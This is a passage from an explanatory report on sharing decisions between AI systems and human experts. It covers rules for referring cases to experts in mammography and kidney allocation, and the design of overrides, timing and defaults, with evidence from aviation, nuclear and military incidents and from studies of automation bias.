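| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Radiologists | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the setting that reduced false alarms, the number of women called back fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000, and the average number of human readings per mammogram fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The other setting found about 14 more cancers than the radiologists did, but produced about 250 more false alarms. The researchers still counted its specificity as no worse, because they allowed a margin of 5 percentage points.

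Their tuberculosis results show that referral can add little when the AI is already strong. They used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and five commercial AI systems, all more accurate than the radiologists. CoDoC improved three of the systems, but not the two strongest. To check whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC refer cases in up to ten separate ranges of AI scores and gave it the answers to the test cases. Even then, it barely improved on those two systems. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying radiologists to review referred cases.

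All these tests were simulations using opinions clinicians had already recorded, so they show how well a rule would have sorted past cases, but not how radiologists would behave if software chose their cases. Other researchers have since built on the idea. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74 to 92 percent. The model was better than the radiologists at diagnosing early scarring but worse at diagnosing cirrhosis.

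### Referring when uncertainty could change the action

Another approach is to refer a case to the expert when the confidence interval for a probability includes the point at which the best action changes, because more certainty could then change what to do. Suppose 12 of 20 similar past cases turned out well. The estimated chance of success is 60 percent, with a 99 percent confidence interval from 33 to 82 percent. If 1,200 of 2,000 turned out well, the estimate is the same but the interval runs only from 57 to 63 percent. If the best action changes at 67 percent, which only the first interval includes, the case goes to the expert when there are 20 past cases but not when there are 2,000.

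*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, October 2026) applied this rule to donated kidneys. American organ agencies offer each kidney to patients in order of priority. Kidneys deteriorate while the offers go out, and nearly 30 percent of those recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted. An agency can depart from the order to place a kidney faster, but then it passes over patients with higher priority.

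The models estimate the probability p that a patient in one of the first 100 places will accept the kidney. The researchers gave a cost of 1 to keeping a kidney in sequence when none of those patients would take it, and a cost of β to moving a kidney that one of them would have taken. The expected costs are:

keep in sequence: 1 − p

move out of sequence: β · p

The two expected losses are equal when p = 1/(1 + β). The researchers set β at 0.5, so the threshold is two thirds. A kidney with a 60 percent chance of early acceptance should therefore leave the sequence, because the expected loss is 0.4 if it stays and 0.3 if it moves.

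This rule can keep cases that Chow's rule would refer. For one group of kidneys, the interval for the chance of an early taker ran from 68 to 76 percent. About a quarter of these kidneys would probably have no early taker, but keeping them in sequence is still the better choice because the whole interval is above the two-thirds threshold.

#### Two readable models and a stand-in for the expert

Pollack and colleagues used two interpretable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest (a large collection of decision trees). Each model recommends an action only if its whole interval is on one side of the threshold, and otherwise abstains. The system acts if the models agree on an action or if only one recommends an action. It refers the kidney to the expert if the models conflict or both abstain.

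The system resolved 93.5 percent of the 21,574 test kidneys and referred 6.5 percent. Both models had abstained on 1,043 of the 1,393 referred kidneys and disagreed on the other 350.

XGBoost, an opaque model, made the decisions about the referred kidneys in place of a human expert, so the study does not measure expert performance or show whether referral to a person would help.

It does measure the price of using readable rules. The decision tree alone was 78.8 percent accurate, the full random forest 80.1 percent and XGBoost 81.5 percent. The combined system, with XGBoost deciding the referred kidneys, was 80.2 percent accurate. Its average decision cost was 9.1 percent higher than that of XGBoost alone. Most of the extra cost came from kidneys on which only one of the two readable models had made a recommendation:

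| Recommendations from the two readable models | Share of kidneys | System's accuracy | XGBoost's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both recommended the same action | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only one recommended an action | 14.2% | 58% | 66% |
| Both abstained or they conflicted | 6.5% | Referred | 70.4% |

Low accuracy can be acceptable here, because the cost rule deliberately moves some kidneys that would probably have been accepted early. But the system also had higher costs than XGBoost on the kidneys in the middle row. Referring those too would have raised the share of kidneys referred from 6.5 to 20.6 percent and cut the extra cost from 9.1 to 3.1 percent. An agency considering this stricter rule would need to know how its own staff perform on those kidneys.

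#### Checking the rules against medical research

The models learned from past acceptances, which may reflect outdated habits. Because the rules are readable, an expert can look for such habits by checking 113 rules instead of reviewing thousands of kidneys. In a trial, Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent based on GPT-6 check the rules. It chose 20 sources, mostly research papers, and compared the rules with them. It recommended keeping 62 rules, sending 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight.

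Six of those eight rules moved kidneys out of sequence because of high creatinine, a sign of recent kidney injury. Recent studies suggest that such kidneys can last as long as others after a transplant, so the agent proposed keeping them in sequence. If an agency followed all the agent's advice, the system could still make the decision for 81 percent of the test kidneys.

The agent chose both the papers and the criteria for judging the rules, and clinicians have not checked its conclusions. The studies behind the proposed reversals concern how well these kidneys work after a transplant, but the models predict whether anyone will accept them. If transplant teams go on refusing kidneys with high creatinine, keeping those kidneys in sequence could waste more of them. The evidence therefore supports changing which kidneys surgeons accept before changing the rule.

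### Mammography screening in practice

The largest trial of AI routing with real patients is MASAI, in Sweden's breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists also used the software to help find suspicious areas.

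| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise their rate by more than 20 percent, and it did. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, but the 95 percent confidence interval was 0.65 to 1.18, so this does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

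Sánchez reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2 percent. The routing rule implies a drop of about 45 percent, since about 90 percent of the mammograms had one reader and 10 percent had two, an average of 1.1 readings instead of 2.

MASAI is strong evidence for this way of sharing work, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test a system that clears women without any human reading. It also cannot separate the effect of routing from the effect of the software's help with detection. Removing a second reader is unlikely to increase the number of cancers found, so the improvement probably came from the software's help. Sánchez adds that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

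In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which AI and radiologists read the same mammograms, AI alone found 98 percent as many cancers as two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the AI rated as high-risk, they would have done about 70 percent fewer readings and missed 2.7 percent of the cancers found at screening. More evidence should come from an English trial launched in November 2026, which is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

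### How routing fails

Referral cannot correct a system's confident errors, because the system does not refer those cases. In the example of 1,000 cases, they make up 20 of the model's 50 errors, so even a perfect expert cannot raise accuracy above 98 percent. The problem was worse in the kidney system, where about nine in ten of the system's wrong decisions, judged by what had happened to the kidneys, concerned kidneys it did not refer. Perfect decisions on the referred kidneys would have raised its accuracy only from 80.2 to about 82 percent.

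A newer model may not fix this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the MASAI software on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent with the older version. But for interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the share was about 45 percent with both versions. Some of those cancers may not have been visible yet. Even so, a programme in which people read only the mammograms with the highest score would skip more than half of those followed by an interval cancer.

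Hospitals can look for confident errors by having experts review a random sample of the cases that the system kept. In the example, a sample of 90 would contain about two errors. The review would correct few of the system's confident errors, but over several months the hospital could use the results to estimate how often the system is confidently wrong and adjust the threshold.

Referred cases may also be hard for people. A physician who is right 85 percent of the time overall could be right only 65 percent of the time on blurred scans and unusual diseases, and would then do worse than the model in the example. In the kidney study, XGBoost was 85.3 percent accurate on the kidneys where the two readable models agreed, but only 70.4 percent accurate on the referred ones. Experts may have trouble with the same kidneys, so a hospital has to measure their accuracy on referred cases separately.

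When the data do not contain the answer, a second opinion on the same data will not help much. Referral is more useful if the expert can get new information, for example by examining the patient, ordering a biopsy or phoning the donor hospital.

Finally, knowing that a case was referred may change the expert's judgment. A physician who knows that the software refers only doubtful cases may trust its answer too little, or order tests she would otherwise have considered unnecessary. Dvijotham and colleagues cite evidence that AI advice can bias clinicians without their noticing, but their simulations could not test the effect of a referral because the clinicians had recorded their opinions without one.

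A scheme like MASAI's refers cases that the AI rates as high-risk, not cases where its rating is uncertain. If the older software's Norwegian results also held in Sweden, about 1 in 18 of the mammograms with a score of 10 would contain a cancer that screening can find, compared with about 1 in 1,100 of the others. A radiologist who knows this has reason to look carefully at the first group, but may look too quickly at the second, which nobody else will check.

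The hospital can weaken the signal by mixing some of the model's confident cases in with the referred ones, without labelling either. The expert then cannot infer the model's confidence from receiving a case, and the hospital can use the added cases as its random sample. However, the expert has to spend time on these added cases, most of which the model would have got right.

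## Building the override: authority, timing and defaults

Once a case reaches an expert, the result also depends on who may use the override, what it can do, and how much time and effort it takes. Most of the evidence on these design choices comes from aircraft and industrial plants. Their automation is usually simpler than modern AI, but investigators have studied its failures in great detail.

### Who may override

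On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying towards each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, but they heard "climb" from their collision-avoidance system. Both aircraft carried these systems, which coordinate with each other so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

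According to the aviation journalist Learmount, they had already started to descend, and the controller repeated his order seven seconds after the system's instruction. In a cockpit timeline from the BFU, the German accident investigators, one crew member points out that the system says "climb" and another replies, "He is guiding us down." The 757's crew obeyed their system and descended too. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

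The Tupolev's crew overrode the system's correct instruction to climb because a controller with authority gave them a conflicting one. The controller did not know about the "climb" instruction, which his screen did not show. The crew also had no clear rule for settling the conflict. The regulations on collision-avoidance systems were incomplete and partly contradictory, according to Aviation Safety Network's summary of the findings. International rules now give the system's instruction priority over the controller's, according to Code7700, a pilot's website.

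This ranking makes sense in the last minute before a collision, because the two systems have fresher data than the controller and have coordinated their manoeuvres. With more time, the controller's view of surrounding traffic is more useful. An organisation therefore has to decide in advance who ranks above whom, and whether the ranking changes as the deadline approaches. Power grids already do part of this, since grid rules name a lead operator beforehand, for example by region, as Mussi and colleagues note.

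### Whether the expert can stop an action or also start one

A stop function, which European law requires for high-risk AI systems, helps only if stopping is safe. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so an operator who stops its cooling pumps creates a new danger.

In March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania wrongly overrode an automatic safety system. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, although a control room light suggested that it had closed. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically, as they should have, and added water. But the operators saw a high water level in a tank connected to the reactor and concluded that the reactor had too much water, so they turned off one pump and cut the flow from the other. The reactor was in fact losing water, and about half of its core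 melted. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps on.

The accident is a good argument against making every override easy. The operators were qualified, but they had misread the situation, and the controls let them immediately replace a right action with a wrong one. The regulator then required operators to leave the pumps running until measurements met certain conditions, including that the water was well below its boiling point. Locking the controls would have been a poor remedy, because operators sometimes need to reduce the flow. Similarly, a hospital using an AI sepsis alarm could let any clinician start treatment but require a particular test result before anyone stops it.

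On the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots could stop the automation but could not easily undo what it had done. In two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, its MCAS software pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor that moved the stabiliser, but they then had to reverse its effect by turning a wheel by hand. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the switches but could not move the stabiliser by hand because they were flying too fast. According to The Independent, they restored the power to use the electric controls, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

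Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that US investigators argued the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. But the design made recovery harder than it had to be. An override should help the expert return to a safe state as well as prevent the next mistake. For example, switching off an automatic insulin pump prevents the next dose but does not treat a patient whose blood sugar is already too low.

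### What happens if the expert does nothing

Some automated cars let drivers take their eyes off the road in certain conditions, and ask them to take over when those conditions end. Under the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, a car that gets no response must eventually stop by itself. Stopping in a traffic lane is hazardous, but less so than continuing with nobody in control. The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before stopping, and at 130 kilometres per hour it travels about 360 metres in that time.

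Approval systems also need a default for when no one responds. Suppose a hospital's software treats an AI recommendation as approved if no physician answers within an hour. Among recommendations that time out, the catch rate and the false-override rate are both zero, so accuracy is the model's own. If no answer means rejection instead, the hospital blocks the wrong recommendations but also loses the right ones.

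The better default depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. Let a be the share of recommended actions that are right, W the harm of taking a wrong action, and D the harm of failing to take a right one. Acting by default does less harm when

(1 − a) · W < a · D

If 95 percent of the recommended actions are right, carrying them out by default does less expected harm than not acting, as long as a wrong action is less than 19 times as harmful as a missed one. A grid operator might accept that default for a switch that an engineer can reverse a minute later, but a military commander could hardly accept it for an air strike.

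### How much time the expert has

Mussi and colleagues calculate the "last time to decide" by subtracting the time an action needs to take effect from the deadline. Suppose an overloaded power line will disconnect itself 15 minutes after an alarm and the remedy takes five minutes to work, so the engineer has ten minutes to decide. If the AI assistant takes two minutes to compute its options and the engineer spends six on a different alarm, only two minutes are left to decide.

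People also need time to notice a problem and work out what is causing it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation within about four seconds. But one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in 2012, according to a congressional report described by Fortune (2020). The pilots in both crashes had a harder task, because the faulty sensor set off several other warnings. Boeing had also rejected an indicator light for MCAS, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

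When people cannot reliably respond in time, the automation itself has to change. Better training alone would not have been enough here. FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's review of Boeing's redesign, required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how far it could move the stabiliser.

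Experts who review a stream of alerts need a time budget as well:

reviewers needed = alerts per hour × minutes per alert ÷ 60

Handling 120 alerts an hour at three minutes each takes 120 × 3 ÷ 60 = 6 reviewers working without breaks. Six are enough only if alerts arrive at perfectly regular intervals. If alerts arrive at random, each busy spell leaves a backlog that six fully occupied reviewers never have time to clear. If review times also vary around the three-minute average, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of nearly two minutes with seven reviewers and about half a minute with eight.

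A hospital with only three reviewers can spend 90 seconds on each alert, or spend three minutes on half the alerts and ignore the rest. If managers do not choose, the reviewers will probably start to skim.

### Maven and the strike on the Minab school

The United States used AI to help select targets in the war on Iran that it and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Its Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence, and can suggest targets and weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, told reporters that people would always make the final decision (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

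One officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours, without a break, would have had about 86 seconds for each. At three minutes per target, the review would have taken 50 hours, so finishing within a day would have required three officers working around the clock. At half an hour per target, it would have required 21 officers.

The 86 seconds therefore measure pace, and nobody has published how long the reviews took. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that reviewers would normally have checked such targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and that many fixed targets come from lists the military has built up over decades. Targets that software finds during the fighting lack that preparation. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.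 Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check the intelligence.

One strike on the first day hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other reports give different totals. Most accounts agree that military records still listed the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard base, but they disagree about AI's part in the error. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

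In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame. They said the site was probably on an old target list and the military was using AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets. According to Klare, officials also told the *New York Times* that new technology was an unlikely cause. But Klare also describes a preliminary military assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Bloomberg's sources in the internal review said that Maven had recommended the site and that some staff had trusted its recommendations too much. According to EconoTimes, they also said that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists outdated intelligence, staff cuts and reliance on Palantir's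 system among the review's reported findings.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. An outdated record could have entered Maven, and staff could then have approved the site because Maven recommended it. Nobody has shown whether they would have checked more carefully without the software. The sources are mostly anonymous, and some may have an interest in where the blame falls.

More time would not have helped a reviewer who saw only the same outdated record, because the evidence that the site had changed was elsewhere. Albergotti reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that the school appeared in Iranian business listings. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation described by The Decoder. To catch such an error, a reviewer needs a source that the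 system did not use and enough time to consult it. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun using AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026).

### How much effort an override takes

Airbus and Boeing disagree about how far a computer should restrict a pilot. On Airbus airliners since the A320, the computers normally block commands that would take the aircraft past certain limits, such as a maximum bank angle. Aviation Today (1999) cites a limit of 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity), although, judging by the safety margin, the structure could withstand about 3.8 g. The Boeing 777 has soft limits instead. Bartley (2001), a Boeing engineer, explains in the chapter *Boeing B-777* that the control wheel becomes much harder to turn near the bank limit, but a pilot who applies enough force can exceed it.

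Supporters of soft limits can point to a Boeing 747 that rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet towards the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered and everyone survived, although forces as high as 5 g damaged the tail. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have prevented that recovery, but a hard limit on bank angle might have kept the aircraft from rolling over.

Accident statistics do not settle the dispute. Airbus (2023) reports 89 percent fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with this kind of protection. But that group includes Boeing's 777 and 787, and newer airliners are safer in many other ways.

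A soft limit works because pilots rarely encounter it. Hospital staff encounter soft limits all day and often override them. When a clinician orders a drug, the software may warn of an interaction, an allergy or a wrong dose, and the clinician can usually continue with a click or two. In the Canadian hospital data described in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, staff overrode 98 percent of the 850,672 medication alerts displayed in 2023. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49 to 96 percent for interaction alerts in different health systems.

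Many of these overrides are appropriate. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) judged 53 percent of a sample of overrides appropriate. The share was 92 percent for allergy alerts but 12 percent for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. A hospital that looked only at its total override rate would miss this difference. The figures are old, and most recent reports give the override rate without checking whether the overrides were appropriate.

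Better-targeted alerts get more attention. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines warnings about painkillers such as ibuprofen, shown only for patients whose genes make them break down these drugs slowly. Clinicians overrode 37 percent of the 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60 percent for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and about 4 percent for the others. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would do so again. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how software can similarly use records of earlier doses to find allergy alerts that are probably false.

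Another approach is to make dangerous orders harder to override than minor ones. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from a specialist hospital with three levels of alert:

| Level of alert | Number of alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

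The levels covered different problems, so the alert design does not explain the whole difference. Even so, the reminders made up 42 percent of all alerts but little more than 1 percent of interceptions, so the hospital could have removed them from the screen and lost very few interceptions.

Hard stops can also cause harm. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) describes a randomised trial of a near-total block on ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Clinicians gave up the order in 57 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent in the control group, but the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A hard stop therefore needs a quick exception, such as a phone call to a pharmacist who can release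 the order.

### Whether to require a reason or a second signature

Chemical plants and refineries have unusually strict rules for overriding safety systems. Many of these systems are automatic trips, which might close a valve or shut down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. Anyone in the control room can usually start a shutdown, but few people may disable a trip. Staff sometimes have to, for example to test a sensor. A typical procedure, in line with the international standard IEC 61511, works like this:

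1. The person who wants the bypass records which trip it affects, the reason and how long it will last.
2. Someone with separate authority assesses the risk and signs.
3. Staff arrange a substitute, such as an operator who watches a second gauge and can shut the plant down by hand.
4. A key or password activates the bypass, and the control room displays a warning for as long as it lasts.
5. When the time is up, staff restore the trip and check that it works.

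Even a partial bypass changes the risk. Suppose a plant has three pressure sensors and shuts down when any two show a dangerous reading. If a technician disconnects one, the engineers must choose a new rule for the remaining two. Shutting down when either shows danger causes more false alarms, while waiting for both lets one broken sensor prevent a necessary shutdown.

This much paperwork would be excessive for a routine drug alert, but a short reason can still be useful. If a physician selects "patient has taken this drug before", the hospital can check that against the record. It can learn very little from a reason such as "clinical judgement".

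A second signature helps only if the second reviewer can catch errors the first missed. If one reviewer catches half of a model's errors and another independently catches half of the rest, together they catch 75 percent. If both rely on the same outdated database, they may catch only 50 percent. The second reviewer should therefore have different information and ideally reach a judgement before seeing the first reviewer's decision.

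### How control returns to the system

After an override, a system needs a rule for when it may act again. The rule in the original MCAS was dangerous. According to the FAA review, pilots could counteract the software with a switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the false sensor reading continued, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. After acting once, the redesigned version cannot act again until the sensors have returned to normal readings.

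The same problem could arise with an AI system that adjusts a patient's medication every hour. If a physician rejects a dose because a blood test is wrong, the system will probably recommend the same dose an hour later, because the wrong result is still in its data. The system should stay off until someone corrects the result or deliberately turns it back on.

Control can also pass to the expert at a bad moment. Airbus (2023) explains that its older autopilots hand control back to the pilots when sensors fail. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft lost its automatic stall protection, and the crew stalled it, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable instruments, and years of automated flight had given them little practice at this. Airbus designed the A350's autopilot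 to compensate for such failures and stay in control, and has been adding this ability to the A320 and A330 since 2020.

### When the machine should overrule the expert

US Air Force F-16 fighters carry a system that takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up sharply and then returns control. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn. The designers made it wait until almost the last moment so it would rarely interrupt pilots flying low on purpose. The pilot can also override it.

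Such a system can be worth having even if most of its interventions are unnecessary. Suppose, with invented figures, that pilots would crash on ten of every million flights without the system, and that it prevents nine of those crashes but also pulls up needlessly on 100 flights. It does more good than harm if a needless pull-up is less than 9 percent as harmful as a crash, and for a pilot strapped into a fighter, a needless pull-up is usually little more than a jolt.

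In 2008, a faulty unit on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, sent false data to the flight computers, which pushed the nose down at 37,000 feet. The command lasted less than two seconds, according to FlightGlobal, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers. Airbus later redesigned how the computers handle such data.

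There is a strong case for letting the F-16 system overrule the pilot because the pilot has no time left, the danger is clear from the aircraft's path and the terrain, and the intervention lasts only seconds. Few medical decisions meet these conditions. A physician who disagrees with an AI's diagnosis can usually order another test, and the AI has inferred the disease rather than measured it. A closer medical parallel is an infusion pump that blocks delivery of a drug at ten times the normal rate, since a typing error is far more likely than a patient needing that rate.

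## What to show the expert before the decision

Even an expert with the authority and time to override an AI system may decide wrongly because of what the screen shows. Designers choose whether the expert sees the AI's answer, the reasons for it, a confidence score or only the facts of the case, and in what order. A good display helps experts catch more of the AI's errors without leading them to override more of its correct answers.

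### Wrong advice on its own

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how radiologists respond to a bare answer. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, although the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez reports the results by experience:

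| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate, and the false-override rate is 100 percent minus the middle column. Experience more than doubled the catch rate but hardly changed the false-override rate, which was 18 to 20 percent in every group. At these rates, the very experienced radiologists would get about 71 percent of the 40 later mammograms right and the inexperienced ones about 62 percent, compared with 70 percent for accepting every suggestion.

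The experiment shows that wrong advice can sway even very experienced radiologists. It doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

More experienced readers were less swayed by false AI marks in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI marks, some of which were on harmless variations in the arteries. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of the scans with false marks as unremarkable when they read them without the AI, but only 23 percent when they saw the marks. The share fell from 60 to 47 percent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 percent among very experienced ones.

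An AI can also mislead an expert by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without it to 39 percent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking showed the readers looked at these cases less often and for less time. These omission errors may be harder to prevent than false alarms, because a reader can inspect a false mark but doesn't know where to look when a mark is missing.

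Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose to consult a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three cases. In one of these, the patient was a woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, an autoimmune disease. The erroneous advice suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the physicians' case file.

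Bihorac (2026) reports in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* that the physicians with flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent on a score of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, the physicians with flawed advice scored an average of about 23 points lower on those cases. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much worse they would have done without it.

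The problem also occurs with human advice. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from a machine.

### Outcomes that contradict the AI

Experts might learn to distrust a faulty AI by seeing how its cases turn out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

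| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's effectiveness as judged for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's effectiveness as judged for "less sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
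| Correct judgement for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician withheld a useful drug from about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients. In the second, physicians concluded that a useless drug worked, and that it worked better in the patients the AI had classified as sensitive.

The labels affected which evidence the physicians collected. To find out whether a drug works, a physician has to compare patients who took it with patients who did not. In the first experiment, physicians left an average of about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison. In both experiments, physicians who treated more of the "less sensitive" patients also judged the drug more effective for them.

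Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians' deference to the AI was partly reasonable. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease and may have assumed that someone had validated the AI. This justifies their early decisions better than their final judgements, which they made after seeing 60 outcomes.

These results suggest that physicians may learn very little about when to override an AI if their hospital reports outcomes to them one patient at a time. The hospital could instead show them a table comparing the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients, separately for each AI label. In the second experiment, all four cells of that table would have shown a recovery rate of about 70 percent. Vinas and colleagues did not test such a table.

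### Explanations of the answer

Explanations made no significant difference on average in the 2024 meta-analysis, but that average covers very different kinds of explanation. Bihorac describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues that tested one kind, heat maps showing which areas of a chest X-ray the model had used. In the study, 457 clinicians in 13 American states assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below its unaided level, and adding the heat maps recovered little of this loss. Like other heat maps, these did not show what the model had detected in the highlighted areas.

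Language models can explain their advice in words. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for that advice in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The advice was either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

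The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best. They were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice give this only weak support:

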